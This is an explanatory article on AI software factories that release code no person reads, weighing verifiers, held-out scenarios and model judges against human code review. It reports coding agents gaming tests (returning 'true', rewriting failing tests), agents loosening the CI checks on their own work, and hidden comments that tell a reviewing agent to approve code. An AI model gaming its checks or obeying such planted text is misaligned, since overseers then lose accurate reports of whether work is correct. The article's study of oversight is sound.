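# Limits of unattended AI software development and where human review remains necessary

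## What an unattended software pipeline is

In an unattended software pipeline, AI systems write, check and release code, and no person reads the code before customers use it. This breaks with a custom dating to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM formalized the line-by-line inspection of programs in long meetings. In code review, the lighter modern version, a second programmer reads each change on screen and accepts or rejects it before it joins a product's main code. By early 2026, a few small teams had stopped doing code review.

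### One change, with a reader

Suppose a company sells online document storage. A manager at one of its customers can already share folders with any employee, but now wants to share one with an outside contractor. Someone at the storage company writes the request down. This is a specification, a statement of what the software must do, and it may be a single sentence: "A manager can share a folder with a contractor." That leaves many questions open, such as whether the contractor also gets the folders inside that folder, and whether access ends when the contract does. The person who wrote the request settles some of these questions, and the developer who takes the job settles the rest, often without noticing.

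The developer edits the part of the program that controls who may open what, and then writes tests. A test is a small program that runs the real one on a known case and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might create a manager, a contractor and a folder, share the folder with the contractor, and confirm that the contractor can open it. Together, the tests make up the test suite. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), a text for a course on software construction, teaches students to judge a suite by its correctness, thoroughness and size. Thoroughness is difficult because a suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of.

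Next the developer opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review. A server then automatically builds the program with the changes and runs the test suite, a process called continuous integration, or CI.

Then a colleague reads the change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine at Google, using logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. The change's author checks the "diff" (a display of the old and new lines) and the results of automatic checks, then sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises or replies, and the reviewer finally marks the change "Looks Good To Me". The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. For the shared folder, a reviewer might ask what happens to a subfolder called "Salaries".

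After approval, the developer merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main code. The team decides when to release it, then watches for errors and complaints and withdraws the change if something breaks. This last step is necessary even after testing. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026), a report on work at Microsoft, points out that well-vetted software still causes incidents once it runs at real scale and people use it in varied ways.

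### The same change with nobody reading

In an unattended pipeline, a coding agent does the developer's job. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines this agent as a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) that repeatedly reads and writes files and runs commands and tests until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. The agent can also write the tests, but if it misreads an instruction such as "share a folder", its tests will probably contain the same misreading.

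Teams therefore add other verifiers, meaning anything that judges code automatically. A held-out scenario is a test of realistic use that the team hides from the agents writing the code. For the shared folder, a scenario might have a contractor try an old link the day after the contract ends. A model judge is a language model that grades work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. It could grade whether the sharing screen makes it obvious that the recipient is an outsider, which is hard to express as an ordinary test. The strictest verifier is a proof checker, used in formal verification, which confirms a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification written in logic. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the security-software company StrongDM relies on scenarios and model judges in its factory.

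The table follows the folder request through such a pipeline. Details differ between teams.

| Step | What a person used to decide | What replaces that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What "share a folder with a contractor" covers | A person still writes the specification, but an agent fills its gaps |
| Code | How to change the access rules | A coding agent edits the files |
| Tests | Which cases deserve a test | Agents write the test suite; people or other agents write held-out scenarios |
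| Pull request | Whether the change is ready to show | The agent submits it once its own tests pass |
| Review | Whether the change is right and fits the product | Verifiers pass it or fail it |
| Merge and release | Whether and when customers get it | Software merges and releases whatever passes |
| Monitoring | Whether a fault justifies withdrawing it | Agents read error reports, reverse changes and open new requests |

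The top row matters more than it seems to. A developer can ask the product manager about subfolders, but an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. Pavlenko and colleagues note that specifications in ordinary language are inherently ambiguous and sometimes incomplete or inconsistent, which limits how far any automatic check can test code against them. Some of the most advanced recent attempts avoided this problem. According to *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026), they either copied an existing application, whose behavior defined the correct result, or started from a complete formal specification. Few companies have either for a new feature.

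Many working systems automate most of the rows and keep a person at the review step. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) studies two such systems at one company, Socket. In the larger one, about 30 agents ran on a schedule and coordinated through GitHub, a website that hosts code and pull requests. Daily merges rose from 2.2 to about 35. Agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues (reports of bugs and other work to do), so they largely set their own workload. They also wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the CI setup, and seven of those loosened the checks the agents' own work had to pass.

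A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged pull requests, so this was not an unattended pipeline. But one reviewer approved 502 of them without requesting any changes, and a formal approval step is weak evidence that anyone read the code closely.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

When no person reads the code, everything rests on the verifiers, and a verifier can fail in two directions. False acceptance means passing code that is wrong. False rejection means failing code that is correct. Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong (the numbers are invented):

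| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong changes | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes that pass, 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct changes that fail, 4 out of 80, or 5%. Customers care about a third figure, the share of released changes that are wrong, which here is 5 out of 81, or about 6%. This figure also depends on how good the agents are. If half of the submitted changes were wrong, the same verifier with the same two rates would release a batch in which about 21% of the changes were wrong.

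Retrying rejected changes fixes only the faults that the verifier can detect. If the agents redo the 19 rejected changes, with the same odds on each attempt, until all 100 have passed, about 6 of the 100 will still be wrong.

A false rejection of the folder change might come from an old test that requires that only employees can open shared folders. The agent or a person then has to spend time sorting that out. A false acceptance would occur if a version that lets the contractor open "Salaries" passed because no test included a subfolder. Such a change is a plausible-but-wrong patch, meaning it passes the available tests but would fail stronger ones. The damage can spread as later changes build on the faulty one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes an experimental setting for this case, where an agent receives its next request on top of an undetected failure, as if the earlier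 work had passed.

### Levels of automation

The most familiar scale for how much a team has handed over comes from the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, who published *The Five Levels* in January 2026 after seeing dozens of companies try to put AI to work on code. Shapiro modeled it on the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety agency issued in 2013. There are six levels, because the count starts at zero. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, a blog post named after Shapiro's, lists them as follows:

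- Level 0, "spicy autocomplete": the tool suggests code as the programmer types, or the programmer pastes in snippets from a chatbot.
- Level 1, the coding intern: the model writes unimportant pieces, and a person reviews all of them.
- Level 2, the junior developer: person and model work as a pair, and the person still reviews every line.
- Level 3, the developer: the model writes most of the code, and the person becomes a full-time reviewer.
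- Level 4, the engineering team: people work on specifications and plans, and agents do the rest.
- Level 5, the dark software factory: specifications go in and software comes out.

"Dark" refers to robot factories that run with the lights off. FANUC has operated one in Japan since 2001 (Osmani, *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, 2026).

A person reads the code at levels 0 to 3 and no one does at level 5, but level 4 is less clear. Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* paraphrases level 4 as writing a specification, leaving for 12 hours and coming back to check whether the tests pass. The person can also read the code but doesn't have to, so a level 4 team may already be running an unattended pipeline.

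*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) reports that industry discussion has widely adopted Shapiro's scale. A later scale, in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), defines each level by what the agent may do without permission and what a human must still approve. On that scale, too, the human stops approving each step at level 4. Both scales describe a way of working, and one developer can work at several levels in the same week. Phoenix reports working at level 4 on personal projects with strict automatic checks, and dropping back to level 2 on a client's old code with an unreliable test suite.

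### What code review is for

Whether a team can do without a reviewer depends on what the reviewer contributes. Drawing on earlier studies, Monperrus gives code review four goals: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing knowledge between team members, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. In the folder example, the reviewer might find the exposed subfolder, or point out that the new rule belongs in the file where the company keeps all its access rules. By reading the change, the reviewer also learns how contractor accounts work and can fix them when the author is on vacation. The team building the search feature learns that outsiders can now open folders, so it can keep search results from showing them file names they should not see.

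Much of the evidence for these goals comes from *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird. They asked 873 programmers to rank their top three reasons for reviewing code. About 78% included finding defects, and about as many included improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness, such as readability and consistency. About 57% included finding a better solution to the same problem, which the usual list of four goals omits. Knowledge transfer and team awareness were each in the top three for about 38%.

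An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, with any bugs found as a bonus. Expectations of review at Google also vary with the reviewer. According to Reid's summary in *Modern code review*, teammates look for education and accident prevention, while reviewers from other teams act as gatekeepers.

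Verifiers mostly help with defects and conventions. If a team stops reading code, its members must gain knowledge and awareness of the code some other way or go without.

### Three positions

Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every goal of code review, so human review should be mandatory only for high-risk, architecturally novel or legally regulated changes. Osmani argues that a person must keep reading code wherever a mistake would be serious and only a person could catch it, because people who stop reading their software stop understanding it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that, before any code is written, a person approve a list of what must be demonstrated and what evidence will count. The person would inspect that list instead of the code.

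Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a busy reviewer would have noticed the "Salaries" folder and how often a wrong change passes every automatic check. People also disagree about whether a model judge can be used to assess if a sharing screen is clear, or if the code behind it will still be workable in two years. Other open questions are whether access control that holds in every case the company tried will hold for the next customer, whose folders nobody anticipated, and how the teams that already stopped reading code have fared.

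## The case for removing human code review

Some people who want to drop human code review have run software projects without it, and report that they learn more about a program from demanding tests than they would from reading its code. Others argue that human review was never as effective as people believed, and that coding agents now produce more code than people can read.

### StrongDM's factory

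StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can access a company's databases, servers and other systems. On July 14, 2025, Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, set up a three-person AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy says the decision was prompted by a revised version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model, released in October 2024. With earlier models, an agent working alone for a long time accumulated misunderstandings, syntax errors and duplicated code until the program failed. With the new one, long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". If that is right, letting an agent keep working improves the software, and stopping it so a person can read the code mostly causes delay.

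The StrongDM team started from a hunch that it could avoid writing any code by hand. When it publicly described the factory in February 2026, it gave two rules: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be ...". People still decide what the software is for. *Factory*, the project's own summary, also assigns them "systems-level correction", which presumably means repairing the factory when it produces bad code.

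Early results were poor. The agents got further once they had tests to pass, but they soon took shortcuts, such as writing code that simply returned "true". Suppose a test checks that a manager can open a shared folder. A function that always returns "true" passes this test, but it also lets everyone open every folder. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite a failing test to match the code.

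The team responded by writing scenarios, each describing something a user would do from start to finish, and often storing them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorizing answers. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares them to an outside testing team that attacks the product, which is effective but expensive. On its blog, StrongDM says that in this arrangement "validation replaces code review".

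### Scoring software by satisfaction

An ordinary test passes or fails. StrongDM's software often has language models inside it, so the same request can turn out differently each time, and one successful run proves little. The team therefore looks at many runs through its scenarios and asks what fraction would probably satisfy the user. It calls this fraction satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

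In the folder-sharing example, with invented numbers, the team runs four scenarios 50 times each, and a model judge approves 50, 50, 49 and 31 of the runs. Satisfaction is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Of the 20 failures, 19 come from the fourth scenario, where the contractor's expired link still works. The overall score doesn't show that.

A team could deal with this by setting a separate minimum score for each dangerous scenario. McCarthy publishes no scores or release threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether StrongDM did this.

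### Replicas of other companies' services

StrongDM's factory was building software to manage permissions across services such as Okta (employee logins), Jira (work tracking) and Slack (messaging). Testing it thoroughly meant using those services heavily. But live services limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat many unusual ones as an attack.

So the team had agents build imitations of all three, and of Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's API, the set of commands through which other programs use it. The agent wrote a small self-contained program that responded to the same commands, and added a simplified user interface. Taylor later explained that the team kept the copies faithful by aiming for 100% compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, which are ready-made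 code for connecting to a service. If a library written for the real Slack works unchanged with the imitation, the imitation behaves like Slack at least in the ways that library uses.

With the copies running, the team could test thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service. A screenshot in Willison's post shows a stream of simulated employees introducing themselves in the imitation Slack on November 12, 2025.

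McCarthy's economic point is probably the strongest part of StrongDM's case. Engineers could always have built a full copy of a service to test against, but it would have cost so much that they never proposed it to their managers. Agents produce more code than people can review, but they also make this kind of testing cheap, and reviewed software rarely got it. However, a copy built from documentation and client libraries may not reproduce everything the real service does.

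### What it cost, and what became of it

StrongDM also says that a team has "room for improvement" if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and writes that the methods interest him far less at that price. He finds a $200-a-month subscription sufficient for his own experiments with agents.

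The team released some of its work. Attractor, the coding agent at the center of the factory, was released as three text files of specifications with no code. Users build it by giving the files to their own coding agent. The team also released CXDB, which stores the histories of AI conversations, as about 32,000 lines of code. Outsiders can inspect that code, but neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a count of defects, outages or security holes, or compares the software with a product whose code people had reviewed. Their accounts establish that three people built working security software this way, but not how good it was.

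On January 15, three weeks before McCarthy's description appeared, the identity security company Delinea (2026) announced that it would buy StrongDM. It completed the purchase on March 5 for an undisclosed price. Its announcement is about StrongDM's access controls and does not mention the factory.

One of the factory's products appears in the combined company's plans. StrongDM's *Products* lists StrongDM ID, an identity system for people and AI agents, alongside Attractor and CXDB. On March 19, Yubico (2026), a maker of physical security keys, announced with Delinea that customers would be able to use its keys with StrongDM ID. When an agent reaches a serious step, such as releasing software, a person has to authorize that step with a key before the work can continue. The companies present this as a way to run AI software factories with "human-gated deployment". It adds a human decision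 where the original factory had none, although the person with the key need not have read any code. A product for customers is also not evidence that StrongDM's own team brought reviewers back.

McCarthy is now founder and chief executive of Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a speaker biography on the conference schedule site Sched. A company with the same name and business has a website, which does not mention McCarthy. Its page *Build your company's software factory* includes an offer to train a client's own experts to operate a factory. Its *About* page describes the goal as people and AI systems working together with clear ownership and risk controls, which is milder than the two rules of February.

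### Monperrus's argument

StrongDM described a way to work without human reviewers. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argued in June 2026 that most other teams should stop requiring them too. His argument has three premises.

**Agents can serve every purpose of review.** To find defects, an agent can read the full file, the test suite, each function's history and the documentation, while a human reviewer mostly looks at the changed lines. It can also write and test a fix. Automatic tools already enforce formatting, and agents can also enforce conventions such as consistent naming. To spread knowledge, an agent can explain each change and update the documentation when the change is merged, which Monperrus considers more reliable than comments from a busy colleague.

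He gives no separate argument for the remaining purpose, keeping a team aware of its members' work. Elsewhere he admits that teams may lose some of the informal conversation that passes on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for the loss.

**Mandatory human review of agents' code gives only the appearance of assurance.** Review made sense as a second, independent look at a person's work. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right and fit together but contain a subtle error that a human reader will struggle to find. Because the tests have passed and close reading is tiring, the reviewer approves. The Socket reviewer who approved hundreds of pull requests without requesting a change may be an example.

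Human review becomes harder to sustain as the volume of code grows. Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that a two-person team went from 31 merged pull requests in April 2026 to 931 in November. At ten minutes each, reading those 931 would take 155 hours, roughly a full-time job for one of the two. The team instead spends heavily on automatic checks, which consistently cost more to run than its AI.

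In November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as an attempt to shorten the queue of code waiting for review.

**Monperrus believes the drawbacks of human code review already outweigh its benefits.** Monperrus estimates that review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organizations, and adds that it routinely causes delays of more than 24 hours and creates friction between colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues found that reviews at Google are typically much faster. These drawbacks stay the same as agents improve, while the number of faults that only a person would catch keeps shrinking, so at some point review stops being worthwhile.

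He offers no figures for the benefit side, but it is easy to write down what they would have to show. Reading a change is worthwhile when

p × h × D > C

where p is the chance that the change is wrong and has passed every automatic check, h is the chance that a reader would catch the fault, D is the damage it would do, and C is the cost of reading. Suppose that 5 changes in 100 are wrong and have passed the checks, that a reader would catch one of those five, and that each reading costs $50 of someone's time. The team then pays $5,000 to stop one bad change. That is a poor bargain if the typical fault is a crooked button and a good one if it exposes everyone's salary. Better agents reduce p, but they do nothing to D, so the premise is much more convincing for routine changes than for dangerous ones.

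### The evidence behind the premises

Monperrus's paper reports no new experiment. Its main evidence of what agents can do is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which they try to fix real problems reported in popular Python projects. Scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes a project's tests, which is a different skill from noticing what is wrong with a fix that already passes them.

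The scores may also overstate the agents' ability. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) agrees with Monperrus that the role of human reviewers is declining, but it cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models were 76% accurate on material they had memorized and 53% accurate on unfamiliar projects.

Monperrus's evidence on AI code review comes largely from CodeReviewer, a model from 2022, and a 2023 evaluation of similar tools in companies. These systems are several generations old, and current agents probably catch more. That helps his conclusion, but the paper doesn't test this extrapolation by comparing a current agent with a human reviewer on the same changes.

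### Missed defects, shared blind spots and architecture

Monperrus answers five objections. One is that models miss defects and may approve a change without signaling uncertainty, whereas a person who is unsure usually mentions it. He proposes that several independent agents, built on different models and given different instructions, review each change, and that all of them must agree. He also wants developers to train reviewing agents to abstain when they are unsure.

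A team could require every change to pass three verifiers like the hypothetical one in the previous section, which passes 25% of wrong changes and fails 5% of correct ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would pass a wrong change only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). They would also block about 14% of correct changes, because a single failure is enough to block a change. If all three miss the same faults, the second and third won't catch any wrong changes that the first one passed.

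The objection about shared blind spots is that when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the kind of fault the writer tends to produce. Monperrus replies that teams should use models specialized in security for the security check, since recent ones find vulnerabilities better than traditional scanning tools do. That is a reasonable answer for known types of security flaw, but it helps less with a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, which a security model has no special ability to detect.

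One architectural concern is that agents don't understand a system well enough to notice when a change duplicates something or makes future work harder. Monperrus answers that human reviewers rarely notice either. Studies find that their comments mostly concern style and surface defects, so he would protect the design with design documents and separate architecture reviews. This is one of his better replies because it moves human judgment to a stage when people have time for it, though it assumes that somebody writes those documents and keeps them current.

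He gives a similar answer on ethics. In his view, teams should settle whether a change invades users' privacy when they decide what to build, and keep watching for privacy problems after release. He doubts that having a reviewer read individual changes is the right safeguard.

Monperrus is more cautious about deliberate attacks. Someone can hide text in the code, such as a comment, telling the reviewing agent to approve it. This trick does not work on human reviewers, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defense against it.

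He reserves high-risk, architecturally new and regulated changes for people, and agents would also call in a person whenever they were uncertain. His conclusion adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. That exception could be very large. If nobody wrote down that contractors must not see the "Salaries" folder, the sharing feature falls under this exception, but an agent has no obvious way to recognize that a requirement is missing.

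### Tests that the programmer cannot fake

In a March 2026 paper, Roy argues that sufficiently hard tests make reading the code unnecessary. Roy borrows from Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its performance on a test, without understanding how it worked. In the same way, a team could leave the code unread and put its effort into the tests.

Roy tried this on two products. One was a toolkit for automated trading in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and brokers. The other was a platform that generates "signals", which are claims it can check against live data. In each cycle of what Roy calls the Kitchen Loop, an agent picks something a user might want to do and tries to do it. It reports whatever breaks, fixes it, adds tests and merges the change. An automatic check then tests whether anything else has broken. The agent chooses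 what to try by working through a grid of everything the product is said to support. With 10 features, 5 platforms and 4 kinds of action, the grid would have 200 combinations, and the product might be failing unnoticed in any combination that has no test.

Roy distrusts tests written by the agent that wrote the code. In Roy's example, an agent built a service for trying out trading strategies on past data, and all 38 of its unit tests (tests of small isolated pieces) passed. But nobody had started the service and sent it a request. The service accepted jobs, but every one failed because the agent had never connected the price data sources or fee models.

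The tests that Roy trusts check results in the outside world. In the trading toolkit, a test confirms that an action compiles, runs and returns the expected data. It then compares account balances before and after the action, on a private copy of the blockchain, and passes only if the difference is exactly right. A function that always returned "true" would fail because no money would have moved.

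New features go through another check. The agent that built the feature writes a card of exact commands and expected outputs, including at least one bad input that the software must refuse. A second agent, which sees only the card, follows it in a clean copy of the project. Roy uses the weakest available model, since a stronger one might work around gaps in the instructions. Software then checks whether the second agent changed the product's files and treats any change as cheating. This check would have caught the broken trading service. It is less likely to catch a misread request, since the agent that misread it also writes the card. However, models from other companies also review every pull request.

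Over seven weeks and more than 285 cycles, the loop merged over 1,094 pull requests, at about 38 cents each. Roy paid about $350 a month in flat-rate subscriptions for both products, roughly a third of StrongDM's benchmark for one engineer's spending in a day.

Roy also reports "zero regressions", meaning no faults in things that used to work. The count covers only regressions that the automatic check detected in code the loop itself had merged. In every cycle, the loop runs a quick version of the check that tries one scenario per platform. The full version runs weekly. A change that broke something outside these checks would not have been counted. Roy states this limit openly and doesn't claim that the products are free of bugs.

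Another of Roy's results weakens Monperrus's case. Roy deliberately fed bad signals into the second product to test whether its checks would stop them. For more than 70 cycles, the checks caught only a third of the signals that were true but out of date. A panel of three AI models did not help, because its verdicts varied from one cycle to the next. Roy then used a set of fixed rules describing the known kinds of stale claim, which caught every one for over 40 cycles. Monperrus argues that agent reviews have the advantage of being "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict. Roy's panel was not deterministic, and Roy concluded that fixed rules are better than a model's judgment wherever safety is at stake.

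Roy's method also keeps people involved, though it doesn't require them to read the code. The loop stops for human review after three failed cycles in a row, and it takes on no new work while more than ten pull requests are waiting. When quality declines steadily or an obviously bad signal gets through, the loop only warns the operator, who has to be paying attention.

### Robert C. Martin stops reading

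The position reached a much wider audience on July 23, 2026, through a post by Robert C. Martin ("Uncle Bob"), who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code readable. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Martin announced that he was not reading any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he placed "extreme constraints" on the agents, including tests in Gherkin, a format for describing expected behavior in structured everyday language, and mutation testing, in which a tool plants small errors in the code to check whether the tests detect them. Mutation testing directly addresses the "return true" problem because it exposes tests that pass whatever the code does.

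Martin defended this by comparing AI to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Programmers don't check that translation, and Martin wrote in a post quoted in Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) that he had similarly learned to "trust, within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI". The comparison is weaker than it looks because a request like "share a folder" lacks the exact rules of a programming language, so Martin's constraints have to supply the missing precision.

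Some people insisted on reading every line, while others called reading code a bad habit. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who started in 1981 and led teams on several Microsoft products, supports Martin's view but disagrees with both groups.

Martin's account soon became less absolute. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, quotes him on August 19 saying that he "barely" looked at the code, and that controlling the agents took a lot of hard, focused work. By then, his routine was to run the program and have one agent diagnose problems, another fix them, another audit the fixes, and another repair whatever the audit found. By October 12, according to Seemann, he had "walked back on his harness use", the harness being the checks that constrain the agents. This doesn't necessarily mean that he went back to reading code, but those checks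 were his stated reason for trusting code he hadn't read, so the July post is no longer a reliable guide to how he works.

Seemann, once skeptical of AI-written tests, came to think that demanding perfection from agents holds them to a standard that people never met, since even careful reviewers miss errors. As with self-driving cars, the new system only has to be better than the old one. Seemann doesn't claim that it already is, but sees no inherent barrier to it becoming better.

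*Agentic Code Quality* (2026) keeps human code review but identifies particular places where automatic constraints are enough. William Martin goes further in *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026). He treats "I will not read a line of this code" as a fixed condition of his own work, though he admits that it isn't safe to stop reading. He has one model review only the changes, another the whole project and a third only the specification, so that they share fewer blind spots.

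He himself only writes the requirements and tries out the finished product. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores match the games, that no passwords leak and that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. If the product passed these checks, he would ship it, accepting that it might still have problems he hadn't found.

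## The case for keeping a person who reads the code

People can favor keeping a human who reads the code without believing that the reader will catch every bug. Seemann, who writes about how programmers can know that software works, first reacted to unread code by asking how anyone could tell that it was correct, but a second later recognized this as "just a knee-jerk reaction from an old programmer". Some research ranks code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, but Seemann accepts that it was never foolproof.

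The case for keeping a person who reads the code depends on what that person adds to the automatic checks. Supporters argue that a human reader misses different errors than the checks do, understands the system, has a sense of what the customer wanted, and can be held responsible for the result.

### A checker with different blind spots

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School essay about StrongDM, argues that a person testing someone else's code brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes, and "that mismatch is what makes testing useful". At StrongDM, the same kind of model writes the code and judges whether it works, so the mismatch shrinks.

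Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the agents make 100 mistakes and their own tests catch 85 (the numbers are invented). One available reviewer would find 90 of the 100, but those include all 85 that the tests already caught, so this reviewer adds five. Another would find only 40, but ten of them are among the 15 that got past the tests. This reviewer is much worse at finding mistakes in general and twice as useful here. What counts is

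P(the reviewer catches a fault | the tests missed it)

and the reviewer's overall success rate may be a poor guide to it. A person who is slower and less thorough than a model judge could still be worth having, provided that the person's catches fall in the right place.

Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers worked separately on the same task, and their programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. A second AI agent can also pick up the first one's misreading of the task if it reads the first one's code, notes or tests.

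The essay also cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agents that work until the tests pass are targeting the tests, whereas a human reader provides a check that the agents are not targeting. Held-out scenarios also provide such a check, as long as they stay hidden from the agents.

The best reply to the independence argument is that a fresh start provides much of the needed difference without a human. *Who Verifies the Builder?* tested this on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. The researchers counted how many of 46 faulty versions the tests caught, each version made by a small edit to a correct program. Five runs gave 230 chances to catch a fault.

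The builder's own tests caught 196. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 221. It wrote its first tests from the specification before looking at the code. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 200 in the same role. These figures correct for a defect in the researchers' test setup. The fresh copy removed most of the misses, while using another company's model helped much less.

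This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The study used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of using a different company's model from the effect of a weaker tester. The builder also wrote correct code every time, so it never produced the failure at issue in the essay, in which builder and checker share a misreading. How often different models make the same mistakes is a separate measurement. No person took part, so it is unknown whether a human reader would have caught the nine that remained.

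### Somebody has to be able to fix it

The Stanford essay accepts that agents may write better code than people do. Its greatest concern is that when that code breaks, "nobody will know why" or how to fix it, because people will have stopped reading the code years earlier.

Suppose a customer reports that contractors can see its salary files. Someone who has reviewed changes to the access rules knows roughly where to look. A team that has never read the code asks an agent for a fix, and the fix passes the tests. The team can't easily tell whether it removed the cause or only the symptom.

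Human supervision may also weaken over time. StrongDM's people are supposed to supervise by designing scenarios and watching scores. The essay describes this as the kind of arrangement in which confidence grows, scrutiny fades and people lose the skills needed to catch a serious failure. That seems plausible, since people who know how programs usually fail can write better scenarios. But the essay doesn't measure the decline, which requires experiments on developers' comprehension.

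Defenders of unread code can reply that someone can still read it when a fault appears, using an agent that searches the whole program, its history and its tests, and reproduces the failure. They can also argue that human understanding of the code doesn't last well, because reviewers forget and change jobs.

Reading code on demand can also take much less time. If the two-person team with 931 merges in a month had five faults to diagnose, and each took an eight-hour day of reading, the team would spend 40 hours reading, compared with about 155 hours to read every change.

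Whether reading the code can wait until after release depends on the damage an error could do. Seemann separates errors that someone can fix after discovering them, such as a misaligned button or a wrongly calculated discount, from more serious ones. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients fatal overdoses because of a software fault. Finding the cause afterward can protect later patients but not those who have already died, so someone has to understand this kind of code before it is released.

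A team can keep its skill without reading every change. If the two-person team read one change in 20, chosen at random, it would spend about eight hours a month, which might be enough to keep its members able to read the code and roughly familiar with it. The need to understand the code is a good reason to read some changes, and to read closely the parts that could do permanent harm, but it doesn't justify a rule that someone must read every change.

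### When the request itself is wrong

A program can do exactly what the specification asks and still be wrong, because the specification was wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes this with a scheme by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be what the customer needs, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the software will run, and P the program. Development has succeeded when

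P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees" and ∧ means "and". The program has to guarantee the specification, and the specification has to guarantee what the customer needs, given the assumptions.

In the folder example, the specification S is "A manager can share a folder with a contractor". The requirement R is that contractors get the files they need and nothing confidential. S satisfies R only under an assumption, W, that nobody wrote down: managers don't keep salary files inside project folders. If a manager at one customer does, W is false, and a contractor can read the salary files even though the agents' program, P, matches S. A verifier that compares P with S won't find the problem, however independent it is.

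A person reading the change might see that it opens every subfolder and ask whether anyone wants that. The reader may know things nobody wrote down, such as how this customer organizes its files or what a salesperson promised last month. Seemann, who thinks software engineering comes down to quick feedback on predictions that could turn out false, makes a related point about tests. The most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write tests before code, is leaving out a test, and a team may not realize that it is missing.

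A counterargument is that a fault in the request is easier to find by checking the request or the finished feature than by reading the code. Someone who knows the customer could read one sentence about sharing folders, or try the feature for five minutes. An agent may also ask a question that reveals the fault.

For *Who Verifies the Builder?*, researchers deliberately left five points open in the specification for the documents service. One was whether the rule to ignore capitalization covered characters outside the basic English alphabet. Another was whether the software should accept an empty "idempotency key", the label that stops a repeated payment request from charging twice. Fresh copies of the builder's model, given only the specification, flagged the first point in seven of ten runs and the second in eight.

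Neither the builder nor a fresh verifier given both the code and the specification raised either point. This weakens the claim that reading code exposes bad requests. Code already contains an answer to every open question, so a reader who finds the answer reasonable may not notice that there was a question. People may be better at this than models, but the study doesn't test them.

The verifiers also didn't ask whether an administrator may read everybody's documents, a question closer to the salary folder case and the paper's own example of something people should settle. An agent can tell from a specification that a rule about capital letters is vague, but who should see whose files depends on the company, and the text alone gives the agent little information about that. The argument from unstated intent shows that someone who knows the customer has to be involved, but it is a much less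 convincing reason for that person to look at code.

### Who answers for the damage

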